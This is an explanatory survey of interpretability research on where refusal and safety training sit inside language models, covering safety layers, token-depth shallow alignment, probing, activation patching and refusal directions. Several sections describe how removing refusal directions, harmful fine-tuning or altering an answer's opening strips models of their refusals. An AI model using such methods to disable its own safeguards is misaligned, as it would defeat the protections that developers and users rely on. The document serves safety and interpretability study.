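# Is safety training localised in particular layers or regions of a language model?

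## What it means for safety to be located somewhere in a model

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and decline requests for harmful help. The model is called the base model before this safety training and the aligned model after it. A refusal is an answer in which the model declines a request as harmful.

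A small change to an aligned model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), to the vectors it computes while running, or to the wording of a prompt can stop it from refusing harmful requests. One appealing explanation is that safety training acts on only a small part of the model, so a small change is enough to disrupt its effect. Testing this explanation requires defining "part" and "located" first, because researchers use both words in several conflicting ways.

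### From a request to the first word of an answer

Suppose a user asks an aligned model how to break into a house. The model splits the request into tokens and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. In the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes, which is typical of mid-sized models, each vector has 4,096 numbers and passes through a stack of 32 layers. This stacked design is the transformer. Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (a small feed-forward network), and neither part replaces the vector. Each adds something to it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) presents the whole architecture this way, as a running vector for each token, the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

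h′ = h + Attention(h)

and then passes on

h′ + MLP(h′).

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, gives the sum over all layers, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation. In a model with 32 layers, the final vector is the embedding plus 64 terms, one from each layer's attention part and one from each layer's MLP.

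The attention part moves information between tokens. Each of its several heads computes how much weight a token should give to each earlier token, then adds in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The vector at "house" can therefore carry information about "break into". The MLP works on each token separately. It expands the vector into a much longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and compresses the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are called neurons.

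Each position in the prompt can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last one has access to the entire request. The model converts the final vector at that position into a probability distribution over its vocabulary and samples a token from it. If the request is harmful, a base model might well sample "Sure", while an aligned model will almost always sample the opening of a refusal. The model then appends the token to the text and repeats the process.

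A refusal therefore begins as a sum of 65 terms in a single vector. It is hard to tell which terms are responsible, because each layer computes its contribution from what the earlier layers have left in the stream. Removing a term at layer 10, for example, also changes what layers 11 to 32 add.

### How training produces refusals

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) summarises the usual methods of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals and adjust its weights to make those refusals more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's comparisons of answers to train a separate reward model to predict their preferences, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language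 model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model.

All of these methods grade text without specifying which weights should change. The training algorithm adjusts any weight that affects the grade, unless the developer has frozen it. Researchers have to find out afterwards whether the result is concentrated or spread out.

### The localised view and the distributed view

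On the localised view, the weights responsible for refusal are concentrated in particular matrices and a particular range of layers. Zong and colleagues adopt this hypothesis and link it to fragility. If a small subset of weights accounts for a disproportionate share of the behaviour, an update that changes that subset does disproportionate damage. The view leads to three testable predictions. Changing the safety region (the layers, neurons or weights in question) should change refusal. It should leave the model's utility, meaning its general ability on ordinary tasks, largely unchanged. Researchers should also find the same region whichever harmful requests they use to look for it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, call these properties reliability, locality and convergent identifiability. They note that earlier work had checked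 the first two to some extent but had not verified convergent identifiability.

The distributed view holds that safety is spread through the network and mixed with general ability, because refusing a request requires understanding it. To decline the break-in request, a model has to work out what the request means, which is an ordinary language skill. Li and colleagues suggest that the circuitry relevant to safety may vary with the input, and that when someone freezes one region, other neurons may take over its function. If this is right, searches that use different harmful requests should find different regions. Removing any one small part should either have little effect, because other parts compensate, or damage the model's general ability along with its refusals.

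Intermediate positions are possible because safety can be more or less concentrated. Zong and colleagues, for example, describe it as both localised and sensitive to interactions between parts. Fragile safety is not necessarily localised, because a behaviour that depends on a long chain of parts spread over every layer also fails when one of them breaks.

### Parts of a network and regions of a space

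"Place" can mean a part of the network, such as a layer, a head, a neuron or a single weight. These parts exist whether or not the model is running, and a researcher can count, freeze or delete them. Researchers have not agreed on which unit to use. Among the methods that Li and colleagues compare, one picks out single weights and another runs of consecutive layers. A third picks out whole rows or columns of a weight matrix under the name "neurons", a word that usually means single hidden units in an MLP. A fourth covers only LoRA matrices, which are small add-ons that developers train in place of the full weights.

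"Place" can also mean a region of representation space. For each prompt, the 4,096 numbers in the residual stream after layer 15, at the last token, are the coordinates of a point. The points for harmful requests may gather in one area or lie further along some axis than the points for harmless ones. A single axis is called a direction, and several axes together span a subspace. Heads and MLPs in many layers can all move a point in the same direction, because their outputs are added together in the residual stream. A direction also need not correspond to any one neuron. Barez and colleagues explain that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, and that the residual stream has no inherently meaningful coordinate axes. They also caution that a direction that steers refusal may not be the model's only representation of refusal.

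Claims about where safety training changes a model's weights do not carry over to where it acts in representation space, or vice versa. Safety training could change weights in all 32 layers and still affect only the vectors in one small region of representation space, such as those produced by plainly worded English requests. It could also change a single layer and shift nearly every vector that passes through it. Li and colleagues study only weights and leave open whether the regions they find correspond to anything coherent in representation space.

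### Four senses of "located here"

The claim that safety is located at a particular place in a model can mean four things. Safety is *readable* there if a simple classifier (a probe) can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using only the activations, the values the model computes, at that place. The place is *necessary* if removing it (ablation) destroys refusal. It is *sufficient* if transferring it creates refusal, for example by copying its activations from a run on a harmful request into a run on a harmless one (activation patching). It is *changed* if safety training altered its weights.

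A made-up model with five parts shows how different meanings of "located" can pick out different parts. The base model already had a request detector, which outputs 1 for any request, and a harm detector, which outputs 1 for any text about doing harm. Safety training added two writers, A and B, which each output 1 whenever the harm detector does, and a bystander, which copies the harm detector's output to a spot that no other part reads. The model refuses when the request detector and at least one writer output 1. Without the request detector, it neither refuses nor answers.

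| Part | Readable | Necessary | Sufficient | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm detector | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Request detector | no | yes | no | no |
| Writer A (or B) | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Bystander | yes | no | no | yes |

Deleting writer A doesn't stop the model refusing, because writer B still triggers the refusal. A researcher who deletes parts one at a time would therefore conclude that neither writer matters, even though the model stops refusing when both are deleted. Deleting the request detector also stops refusals, but it stops ordinary answers too, so a fall in refusals means little unless researchers also measure utility. Copying the harm detector's activation from a harmful run into a harmless one makes the aligned model refuse, but copying its *weights* into the base model has no effect because the base model already has them. Copying writer A's weights would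 make the base model refuse. Researchers who patch activations and researchers who transplant weights can therefore reach different but correct conclusions about which parts are sufficient for refusal.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that necessity and sufficiency usually do not imply each other. Removing components one at a time misses them when either is enough to produce the output, and restoring them one at a time misses them when both are needed. They point to "backup heads" in real networks, which are attention heads that become active when a researcher disables the head that normally does a job. In one study they cite, the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablation showed only about 30% of what the original head contributed.

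*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified setting, that whether patching a part flips the behaviour depends on the difference between the part's activations on the two inputs, while whether ablating it does so depends on the size of its activation on a single input. These two quantities can be unrelated. The request detector in the made-up model is the extreme case. It outputs 1 on both inputs, so patching it changes nothing, but removing it destroys the behaviour.

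Readability is the weakest of the four senses as evidence about what produces a behaviour. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer from a language model's final layer in 74% of the trials the model got wrong, 37 times the chance rate. The information was present, but the model did not use it. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found middle-layer activations that changed the model's count when patched, although probes could read hardly any count information from them. Neither experiment tested refusal, but there is no obvious reason to expect refusal to be an exception.

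### Layer depth and token depth

The word "shallow" also causes confusion because it can refer to layer depth or token depth. Layer depth is how far up the stack of layers something happens. Token depth is how many tokens into an answer safety training still has an effect. The best-known finding about shallowness, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), concerns token depth.

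They took 330 harmful requests from a standard test set and paired each with a harmful answer, which a different, compromised model had written. They then fed the same request and the same answer, up to a given token, to an aligned model and to its base model, and compared the two models' probabilities for the token that comes next. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ p(v) · log [p(v) / q(v)],

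where p(v) is the probability that the aligned model gives to token v, q(v) is the base model's probability for it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero when the models agree exactly. If only "I" and "Sure" were possible, and the aligned model gave them 95% and 5% while the base model gave them 5% and 95%, D would be about 2.65 (with natural logarithms).

For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence averaged over the 330 pairs was far higher at the first few tokens than later on. Further into a harmful answer, the aligned model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training. The models' answers to harmful requests fit this pattern. The aligned Llama model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests. The base Llama model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but to only 5.4% when Qi and colleagues started its answer with "I cannot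 fulfill". It seems the base model could already continue a refusal, and safety training mostly needed to supply the opening.

However, this comparison does not isolate safety training, because a chat model differs from its base model in all of its instruction training. Qi and colleagues also cite earlier work that found a similar fading outside safety contexts. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reports the same decline in newer Llama models, but its base model (Llama 3.1) and aligned model (Llama 3) come from different releases, which further confounds the comparison.

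This pattern is unsurprising given how models are trained. Human-written example refusals do not begin by helping and then stop. In reinforcement learning, the model is graded on its own answers, and once these reliably open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a half-finished harmful answer that could be penalised. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves that if a base model tends to stay consistent with a long enough opening, supervised fine-tuning and DPO barely change its predictions at later positions.

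The pattern depends on how the model is trained. Qi and colleagues extended the effect further into the answer with additional training. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of DPO raised the average suppression of unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of an answer from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that the divergence stays high throughout for a model that reasons before it answers. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), where the model assesses a request before deciding how to respond, the divergence between the trained model and its unaligned counterpart peaks around the token that states the decision.

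None of these curves shows which layers safety training changed. The divergence compares output probabilities, which are computed after the last layer, so a gap at the first token could come from altered weights in layer 2, layer 31 or all 32 layers. Every token of the answer also passes through the same weights, so a training effect that fades after five tokens could still originate in any layer.

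*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that a model can hold a clear internal signal of harm at a token depth where standard safety training has almost stopped affecting what it writes. Researchers inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into partly written harmful answers, then probed the model's internal vectors at those tokens. Harmfulness became easier to read there the further the answer had gone, but it was much harder to read at the answer's ordinary words.

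Token depth can also explain why safety training is fragile without assuming a safety region. If training mainly makes the opening of an answer safe, anything that changes the opening can undo it, however widely the weights altered by training are spread. When Qi and colleagues published the work in 2025, they added the caution that shallow alignment explains a range of vulnerabilities, but not all of them.

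## Comparing layers: where harmful and harmless requests separate

A simple way to look for safety in a model's layers is to run harmful and harmless requests through an aligned model and find the layer where their vectors begin to differ. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) did this with four small chat models in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. They concluded that a short run of middle layers is crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones, and they proposed freezing these "safety layers" during later fine-tuning. They located the layers roughly by comparing vectors, then rescaled weights to find the exact boundaries.

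### The similarity comparison

The comparison uses 100 harmless and 100 harmful questions. After every layer, the researchers record the vector at the last token of each question. They then draw random pairs of questions and compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors, u and v:

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each pair contains either two harmless questions or one harmless and one harmful question. If the averages at some layer were 0.9 for the harmless pairs and 0.7 for the mixed pairs, the angles would be about 26° and 46°, a gap of 20°. A gap means that harmful and harmless questions differ more from each other than harmless questions on different subjects do.

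There is almost no gap between the two curves in the first few layers. The gap grows quickly over a stretch of middle layers, then levels off. Li, Yao and colleagues interpreted the middle stretch as the place where the model detects malicious intent, and used it as their first estimate of the safety layers.

Li, Su and colleagues, a different team, reproduced this pattern on the same four models. They kept the harmless questions and tested each model with ten sets of harmful ones, the original set and nine new samples from a public dataset. The three phases appeared every time, at nearly the same layers. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports the same widening gap between ordinary instructions and harmful requests from jailbreak attacks. It takes the gap as direct evidence of safety layers and concludes that the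 lower layers cannot identify malicious content.

### What the gap measures

The conclusion about the lower layers does not follow, because a chat model's prompt template ends every request with the same tokens. The vector at the last token therefore starts out identical for all requests, and can differ only after attention brings in information from earlier positions. The two curves must start together, even if a low layer already detects harm at the words "break into".

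The problem with the gap higher up is that harmful and harmless test questions usually come from different collections, and they differ in vocabulary, subject and style as well as in harmfulness. To measure how much this matters, Lee, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier whose only input was which words a request contains (*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, October 2026). They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. It scored 0.992 on two widely used collections, AdvBench for harmful requests and Alpaca for harmless ones. Any network that represents words and topics could therefore separate these two sets.

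Lee and colleagues therefore took 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests from a single source, where words alone gave scores of 0.834 to 0.846. They trained separate linear probes on the last-token vectors of three aligned models and their base models, at four depths between 30% and 75% of the way through the layers, giving both versions of each model identical tokens. Probes on the aligned models scored 0.946 to 0.976, and those on the base models scored 0.907 to 0.944. At layer 14 of Llama 3.1, the scores were 0.972 for the aligned model and 0.944 for the base model. Most of the ability to tell these requests apart was present before safety training, and the small remainder could come from instruction training in general.

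In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had reached a similar conclusion with simple classifiers. They found that base models already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The base models lacked a later step. When Zhou and colleagues translated the middle-layer vectors of aligned models into vocabulary words, they got words with an emotional tone, positive for normal requests and negative for malicious ones. The vectors from the base version of Llama 2 translated into formatting words such as "answer" for both. On this account, safety training mostly connects an existing recognition of harm to a response.

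Li, Yao and colleagues also tested base models but drew the opposite conclusion. They repeated the similarity comparison on the base versions of three of their four models (the developer of Phi-3 had not released one) and argued that alignment produces the safety layers, according to Baek's seminar slides on the paper. The two results may be compatible, because a probe can easily detect a difference that has almost no effect on cosine similarity.

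To see how, suppose every vector is the sum of three parts: a part c that all requests share, a part t that depends on the subject, and a step of length a along a single harm axis, forwards for harmful requests and backwards for harmless ones. If the parts are roughly at right angles, and so are the subject parts of different requests, the cosine similarity of harmless pairs exceeds that of mixed pairs by

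2a² / (‖c‖² + ‖t‖² + a²)

If ‖c‖² and ‖t‖² are both 100 and a is 0.3, the gap is 0.0009, too small to see on a plot. But if the variation between subjects is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, its standard deviation along the harm axis is only about 0.16. The two groups are 0.6 apart on that axis, so a probe that reads it would have an AUROC above 0.99. If training raised a to 5, the gap would grow to 0.22, but the probe's AUROC could barely improve. Safety training could likewise produce an obvious gap by enlarging a difference that the base model already had.

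A model can also represent harmful requests differently from harmless ones and still fail to refuse them. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned six aligned models on 100 harmful examples each, which cut their refusal rates on harmful test requests from at least 91% to at most 6%. Probes trained on the original models could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned ones. Across 72 combinations of model, depth and training run, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995, and they outperformed the words-only classifier in 67 of the combinations.

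The probes still ranked the requests well, but their original cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" was right at most 60% of the time in 49 of the 72 combinations. Fine-tuning had shifted the vectors of both groups together, past the old boundary. If the model's own later layers rely on something like a fixed cut-off, such a shift could switch off refusal while preserving the information that distinguishes the two groups. Lee and colleagues did not test this, and they caution that recalibrating a probe does not show that refusal has returned.

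### Rescaling a run of layers

The second part of the safety-layers method intervenes on the model, so it could in principle show more than that harmful and harmless requests can be told apart in these layers. Li, Yao and colleagues started from the layers where the gap widens, multiplied all the weights in the run of layers by a constant, and counted how many of 731 harmless but alarming questions the model refused, such as "How to kill a Python process?" Over-refusal is a better measure here than refusal of harmful requests, because an aligned model already refuses nearly all harmful requests and that count has little room to rise.

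They then extended the run by one layer and counted again. They reasoned that, with a constant above 1, adding a layer that carries safety should raise the count, while adding an unrelated layer should lower it because safety-related weights then make up a smaller share of what has been amplified. They therefore placed the boundary where the count peaked. With a constant below 1, the expected effects reverse, so they placed it at the minimum. The search gave layers 6 to 12 for Llama 3 8B, 6 to 14 for Llama 2 7B and 11 to 15 for Phi-3-mini, each of which has 32 layers. For Gemma 2B, which has 18, it gave layers 6 to 11.

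Li, Su and colleagues could not reproduce this part. The original code for deciding whether an answer counts as a refusal was not available, so they built two substitutes, a list of refusal phrases and a GPT-4 judge. Neither reproduced the published refusal count for Llama 2, even before any rescaling. For Phi-3-mini, the minimum that should mark the upper boundary seemed to fall at the very last layer. Poor scoring is unlikely to explain these results, because the GPT-4 judge's labels closely matched those one team member gave by hand to 100 answers per model (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.88 to 0.98).

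They next ran the search on two new sets of harmless but alarming questions, each as large as the original. They kept the lower boundary at its published starting position and searched for the upper one. For Llama 2, the curves had several peaks, which is hard to reconcile with a single contiguous block. Across the question sets, the peaks fell at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 for Llama 2, whose published upper boundary is 14, and at layers 13, 16 and 28 for Llama 3, whose published upper boundary is 12. For Phi-3-mini, the new questions gave no minimum, and for Gemma, even the original questions gave a curve too smooth to mark a boundary.

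The part of the method that replicates shows only that harmful and harmless requests can be told apart inside the model. The test of which layers influence refusal gives different results for different question sets. This failure does not prove that no layers influence refusal. Without the original scorer, we can't tell how much of the discrepancy comes from scoring. The variation between question sets is stronger evidence against the method, because the same judge scored all of them.

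### Rescaling one layer at a time

A simpler design rescales each layer on its own. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, used it to find a layer for LARF, their method for spotting training examples that weaken safety. For each layer l and a small constant α, they multiplied the weights by 1 + α and then, separately, by 1 − α. They counted refusals of harmless but alarming questions in both cases, and scored the layer by

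k = max over α of (refusals at 1 + α − refusals at 1 − α) / α

with α set to 0.1 and 0.2. Larger changes made many layers behave erratically. Even small ones are cruder than they look, because information in the attention part passes through two weight matrices in a row. Multiplying both by 1.1 makes the part's output 1.21 times as large, before counting any change in which tokens the heads attend to.

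The highest score went to layer 13 in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 and to layer 18 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. As a check, the researchers ranked the examples in a harmless instruction dataset using the vectors at each layer from 11 to 31, then fine-tuned Llama 3 on the 1,000 riskiest-looking examples from each ranking. Fine-tuning on layer 13's selection damaged safety the most. This supports layer 13 as a good place to read a safety-related signal, but does not show that it produces refusals. The scan began at layer 11 because the researchers accepted from the safety-layers work that earlier layers lack "safety awareness". It therefore could not have picked layers 6 to 10, which make up most of the published range for Llama 3.

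In *SLDR* (October 2026), Zhang, Yuan and colleagues scored all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 with the same formula and took the sign of each score into account. Layer 13 again had the largest effect, at +200. Layer 12 scored −185, so strengthening it made the model refuse less. Layers 10 (+180), 8 (−170) and 15 (+135) followed. Layers 8 and 10 lie below the point where the LARF scan began.

The raw counts behind these scores are modest: a score of 200 corresponds to a difference of 20 refusals at α = 0.1, or 40 at α = 0.2. But if the signs are right, they undermine the original search's assumption that a falling count means the newest layer has nothing to do with safety. The layer could equally have a strong effect in the opposite direction. A run that includes layers of both signs would produce a count that rises and falls as the run grows, much like the several peaks in Llama 2.

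A negative score is also ambiguous when all the test questions are harmless. Strengthening a layer might reduce over-refusal because the layer suppresses refusal in general, or because it helps the model distinguish harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process, from harmful ones.

Other ways of ranking layers give different results. Zhang and colleagues compared their scores for Llama 3.1 with three measures from earlier defences against harmful fine-tuning. The first, based on the size of an optimised change to the weights, ranked layers 8 to 17 highest. The second, based on how strongly harmful data pulls on each layer's vectors, ranked layer 0 first, followed by layers 18 and 19. The third, based on attention patterns, ranked layers 0 to 4 highest. Their top-ten lists shared four, four and two layers respectively with Zhang and colleagues' list, while two lists of ten layers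 drawn at random from 32 would share about three.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a small module to repair models damaged by malicious fine-tuning. It restored refusal whether they put it in the two layers with the highest and lowest scores or in all the other layers. The damaged Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 49.4% of test requests. This fell to 0.1% with the module in the two chosen layers and to 0.2% with it in the others. For Qwen2.5, the corresponding figures were 3.2%, 0.2% and 0.9%.

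### How the reported depths compare

Some studies place safety in much later layers. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) examined every layer of three aligned models in eight languages. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a residual-stream vector down into a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. At each layer they looked for the features whose activity at the end of the prompt best predicted whether the model's answer would be harmful or harmless. In the first third of the layers, no feature was a useful predictor in any language. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the strongest features for both outcomes were in the last third for all eight languages. The same was true of five languages in Llama 3.1, but for English, German and Vietnamese the strongest feature for one of the two outcomes was in the middle third.

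Much of the contrast with the earlier studies comes from the labels. Upadhyaya and Sikdar used only potentially harmful questions and labelled them by how the model answered. Their features therefore track the model's answer, which can be determined well after the model has detected that a request is risky.

Lee and colleagues instead measured depth by activation patching. They ran the original model alongside a copy damaged by fine-tuning, and replaced the copy's entire vector at one layer with the original's throughout the prompt and answer. Patching low layers did not restore refusal, but at a certain depth it returned abruptly. They recorded the lowest layer they tested that restored at least half of it.

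The table gives each position as the layer number divided by the number of layers.

| Study and measure | Llama models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Yao and colleagues: run of layers that most affects over-refusal | 19–38% (Llama 3), 19–44% (Llama 2) | 33–61% (Gemma 2B), 34–47% (Phi-3-mini) |
| Li, Su and colleagues: upper boundary in the same search | 41, 50 and 88% (Llama 3); 50, 63, 75 and 91% (Llama 2) | no clear boundary (Gemma 2B, Phi-3-mini) |
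| LARF: single layer that most affects over-refusal | 41% (Llama 3 and 3.1) | 64% (Qwen2.5 7B) |
| Zhang and colleagues: five layers with the largest effects, either sign | 25–47% (Llama 3.1) | – |
| Lee and colleagues: lowest tested layer where patching restores refusal | 53% (Llama 3.1), 47% (Tulu 3) | 50–81% (OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 14B, Yi 1.5) |
| Upadhyaya and Sikdar: features that best predict harmful and harmless answers, in English | 59 and 72% (Llama 3.1) | 75 and 89% (Qwen2.5 7B), 95 and 90% (Gemma 2 9B) |

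The relative depth differs between models, even when the method is the same. The LARF score peaks 41% of the way through the layers in Llama 3.1 and 64% in Qwen2.5, and the patching depth ranges from 47% to 81%.

Four of the six studies examined Llama 3.1, and the positions they report in that model fall into a plausible order. Lee and colleagues could already separate harmful from harmless requests at layer 9, the lowest they probed, in both the base and aligned models. The layers whose rescaling most affects over-refusal lie between 8 and 15. Patching restores refusal at about layer 17, and the features that best predict an English answer peak at layers 19 and 23. This looks more like a process running through much of the network than a mechanism in one block.

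The patching result fits that reading, because a patched vector carries everything the layers below have added to it. Refusal returns at layer 17 because by then the residual stream holds enough information for the remaining layers to produce it. This does not show that layer 17, or any small group of layers near it, is responsible for the refusal. To settle that, researchers would need to change something narrower than a whole vector or a whole layer.

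## Intervening on activations: one refusal direction, several, or many copies

Removing one direction from a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions leaves the other 4,095 unchanged, so it is a much narrower intervention than removing a layer or a whole vector. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that removing one direction was largely enough to stop 13 open chat models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding the same direction made them refuse harmless ones. Later studies have found more refusal directions, and one small test suggests that each layer might hold its own copy.

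### Finding and removing a direction

Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model. They recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the template tokens that follow the instruction. At each of these places they averaged the vectors in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

d = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Dividing d by its length gives a direction r of length 1. To remove r from a vector x, they subtracted the part of x that lies along it:

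x′ = x − r(r·x)

Suppose the stream had only two dimensions, with averages of (5, 6) for harmful requests and (2, 2) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r is (0.6, 0.8). A harmful request at (6, 5) has a component along r of 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.6. Subtracting 7.6r, which is (4.56, 6.08), leaves (1.44, −1.08). A harmless request at (3, 1) has a component of 2.6, and removing it also leaves (1.44, −1.08). The two requests differed only along r, so the later layers now receive the same input for both. Adding the full difference (3, 4) to the original harmless request moves it to (6, 5), where the harmful one was. In a real model the two would still differ in thousands of other dimensions, and refusal could survive if the model relied on any of those.

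The subtraction gives one candidate for every combination of layer and template token. Arditi and colleagues chose the candidate whose removal most reduced refusal on another 32 harmful instructions. The chosen direction also had to induce refusal when added, barely change the model's predictions on harmless instructions when removed, and come from the first 80% of the layers. The last condition excludes directions that only represent the opening words of a refusal.

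The models came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Three Qwen models normally answered 7 to 10% of 159 harmful requests from a standard test set, and 78 to 84% with the direction removed. Three Llama 2 models normally answered at most 0.5%. With the direction removed, they answered 61 to 80% without their default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), but only 4 to 23% with it. The wording of that prompt did not seem to explain the whole difference. Something besides the direction can therefore sustain refusal in the Llama 2 models.

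The models' general performance changed little. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around misconceptions and stereotypes, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points.

Adding the direction worked less consistently across models. On harmless instructions, it raised Llama 3 8B's average log-odds of opening with a refusal to 7.7, which is close to certainty, but raised Llama 3 70B's only to 0.13, or roughly even odds. Arditi and colleagues also leave open what the direction represents, since it could just as easily be harm or danger as refusal. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that the direction is not specific to English.

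### Few dimensions, not few layers

This result shows that refusal depends on few dimensions, but it doesn't show how many layers are involved, because Arditi and colleagues removed r at every token and at two points in every layer. Suppose the final vector in a 32-layer model is the sum of 65 terms and has a component of 6.4 along r. A single MLP in layer 12 might have written all of it, or each of the 64 attention and MLP parts might have written 0.1. In both cases, removing r everywhere brings the total to zero and the model stops refusing.

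The researchers added the direction at only one layer, but that doesn't locate refusal either, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward and any later layer could be the one that acts on it. The layer that supplied the best direction doesn't locate refusal either. It was 26% of the way up in Llama 2 70B and 78% in Qwen 72B, and it marks only where the two averages gave the most useful direction to remove everywhere else. Refusal can easily be concentrated in one direction without being concentrated in one part of the network. In a small Qwen model, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found no single attention head or attention layer whose removal selectively stopped refusal.

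The training data may explain why refusal depends on so few dimensions. Example refusals tend to open with the same few words, so the training signal from the first token of each refusal pushes the activations in much the same direction. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found that the changes produced by this first-token signal account for the refusal direction in OLMo 2 1B. When the model was fine-tuned on refusals with more varied openings, the changes spread over more dimensions and refusal became harder to remove. If larger models behave in the same way, the single direction may result more from how people write refusals than from how networks store safety.

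### Several directions and cones

The difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests is a crude way to find a refusal direction, because the two sets of test requests also differ in vocabulary and subject. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead started from a random direction and optimised it so that removing it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests. Removing the optimised directions had smaller side effects. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the mean-difference direction cut the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the optimised one cut it only to 56.7. The mean-difference direction therefore probably includes some features unrelated to refusal.

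They then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. Given directions b₁ to bₙ at right angles to one another, the cone they span contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. In every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of up to five dimensions. The higher-dimensional cones were patchier. When Wollschläger and colleagues sampled 256 directions from each cone, the least effective ones got much weaker as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models.

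A model can have a cone of refusal directions even if it has only one way of refusing. Suppose one late part of a network triggers refusal whenever two signals add up to more than 4, and a harmful request sets both to 3. Removing either signal leaves a total of 3, and removing any direction between them leaves 3 or less. Removing any direction in this two-dimensional cone therefore stops the refusal, even though a single part of the network makes the decision.

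Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent either. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one could also weaken the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter test, representational independence, which two directions pass if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the other and the model's activations unchanged at every layer. By training for this property, they found several nearly independent directions that still controlled refusal, although each new one tended to be weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, the model answered a larger share of harmful requests as they removed more of these directions together. With four or more removed, that share was larger than when they removed the mean-difference direction.

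Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. They have good evidence for several *signals*, since none of the directions they found seems to be a by-product of another. But these signals could still feed into a single decision, as in the example with the threshold of 4.

The number of directions that matter seems to depend on the model. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) trained a classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests and extracted the directions along which its output changed fastest. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered. The five directions come from this method.

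| Model | Unmodified | One mean-difference direction removed | Five directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 65% | 96% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 80% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 7% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 19% |

Size alone can't explain why removing one direction has so little effect in the two largest models, because it was enough in the older Qwen 72B. Qwen3 models also reason in writing before they answer, which makes refusal harder to remove. As a control, Winninger removed up to ten random directions from the 8B and 14B models and saw no change in refusal. In the 1.7B model, random removals raised the share answered from 22% to 45%, so general damage probably accounts for some of its 80%.

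The extra directions are also not sufficient to induce refusal reliably. In Qwen3 8B, adding the first of the five directions made the model refuse harmless requests. Adding the second made it refuse some, but soon reduced its output to nonsense, and adding the others had no clear effect. Winninger could not say whether this asymmetry comes from the method or the model.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

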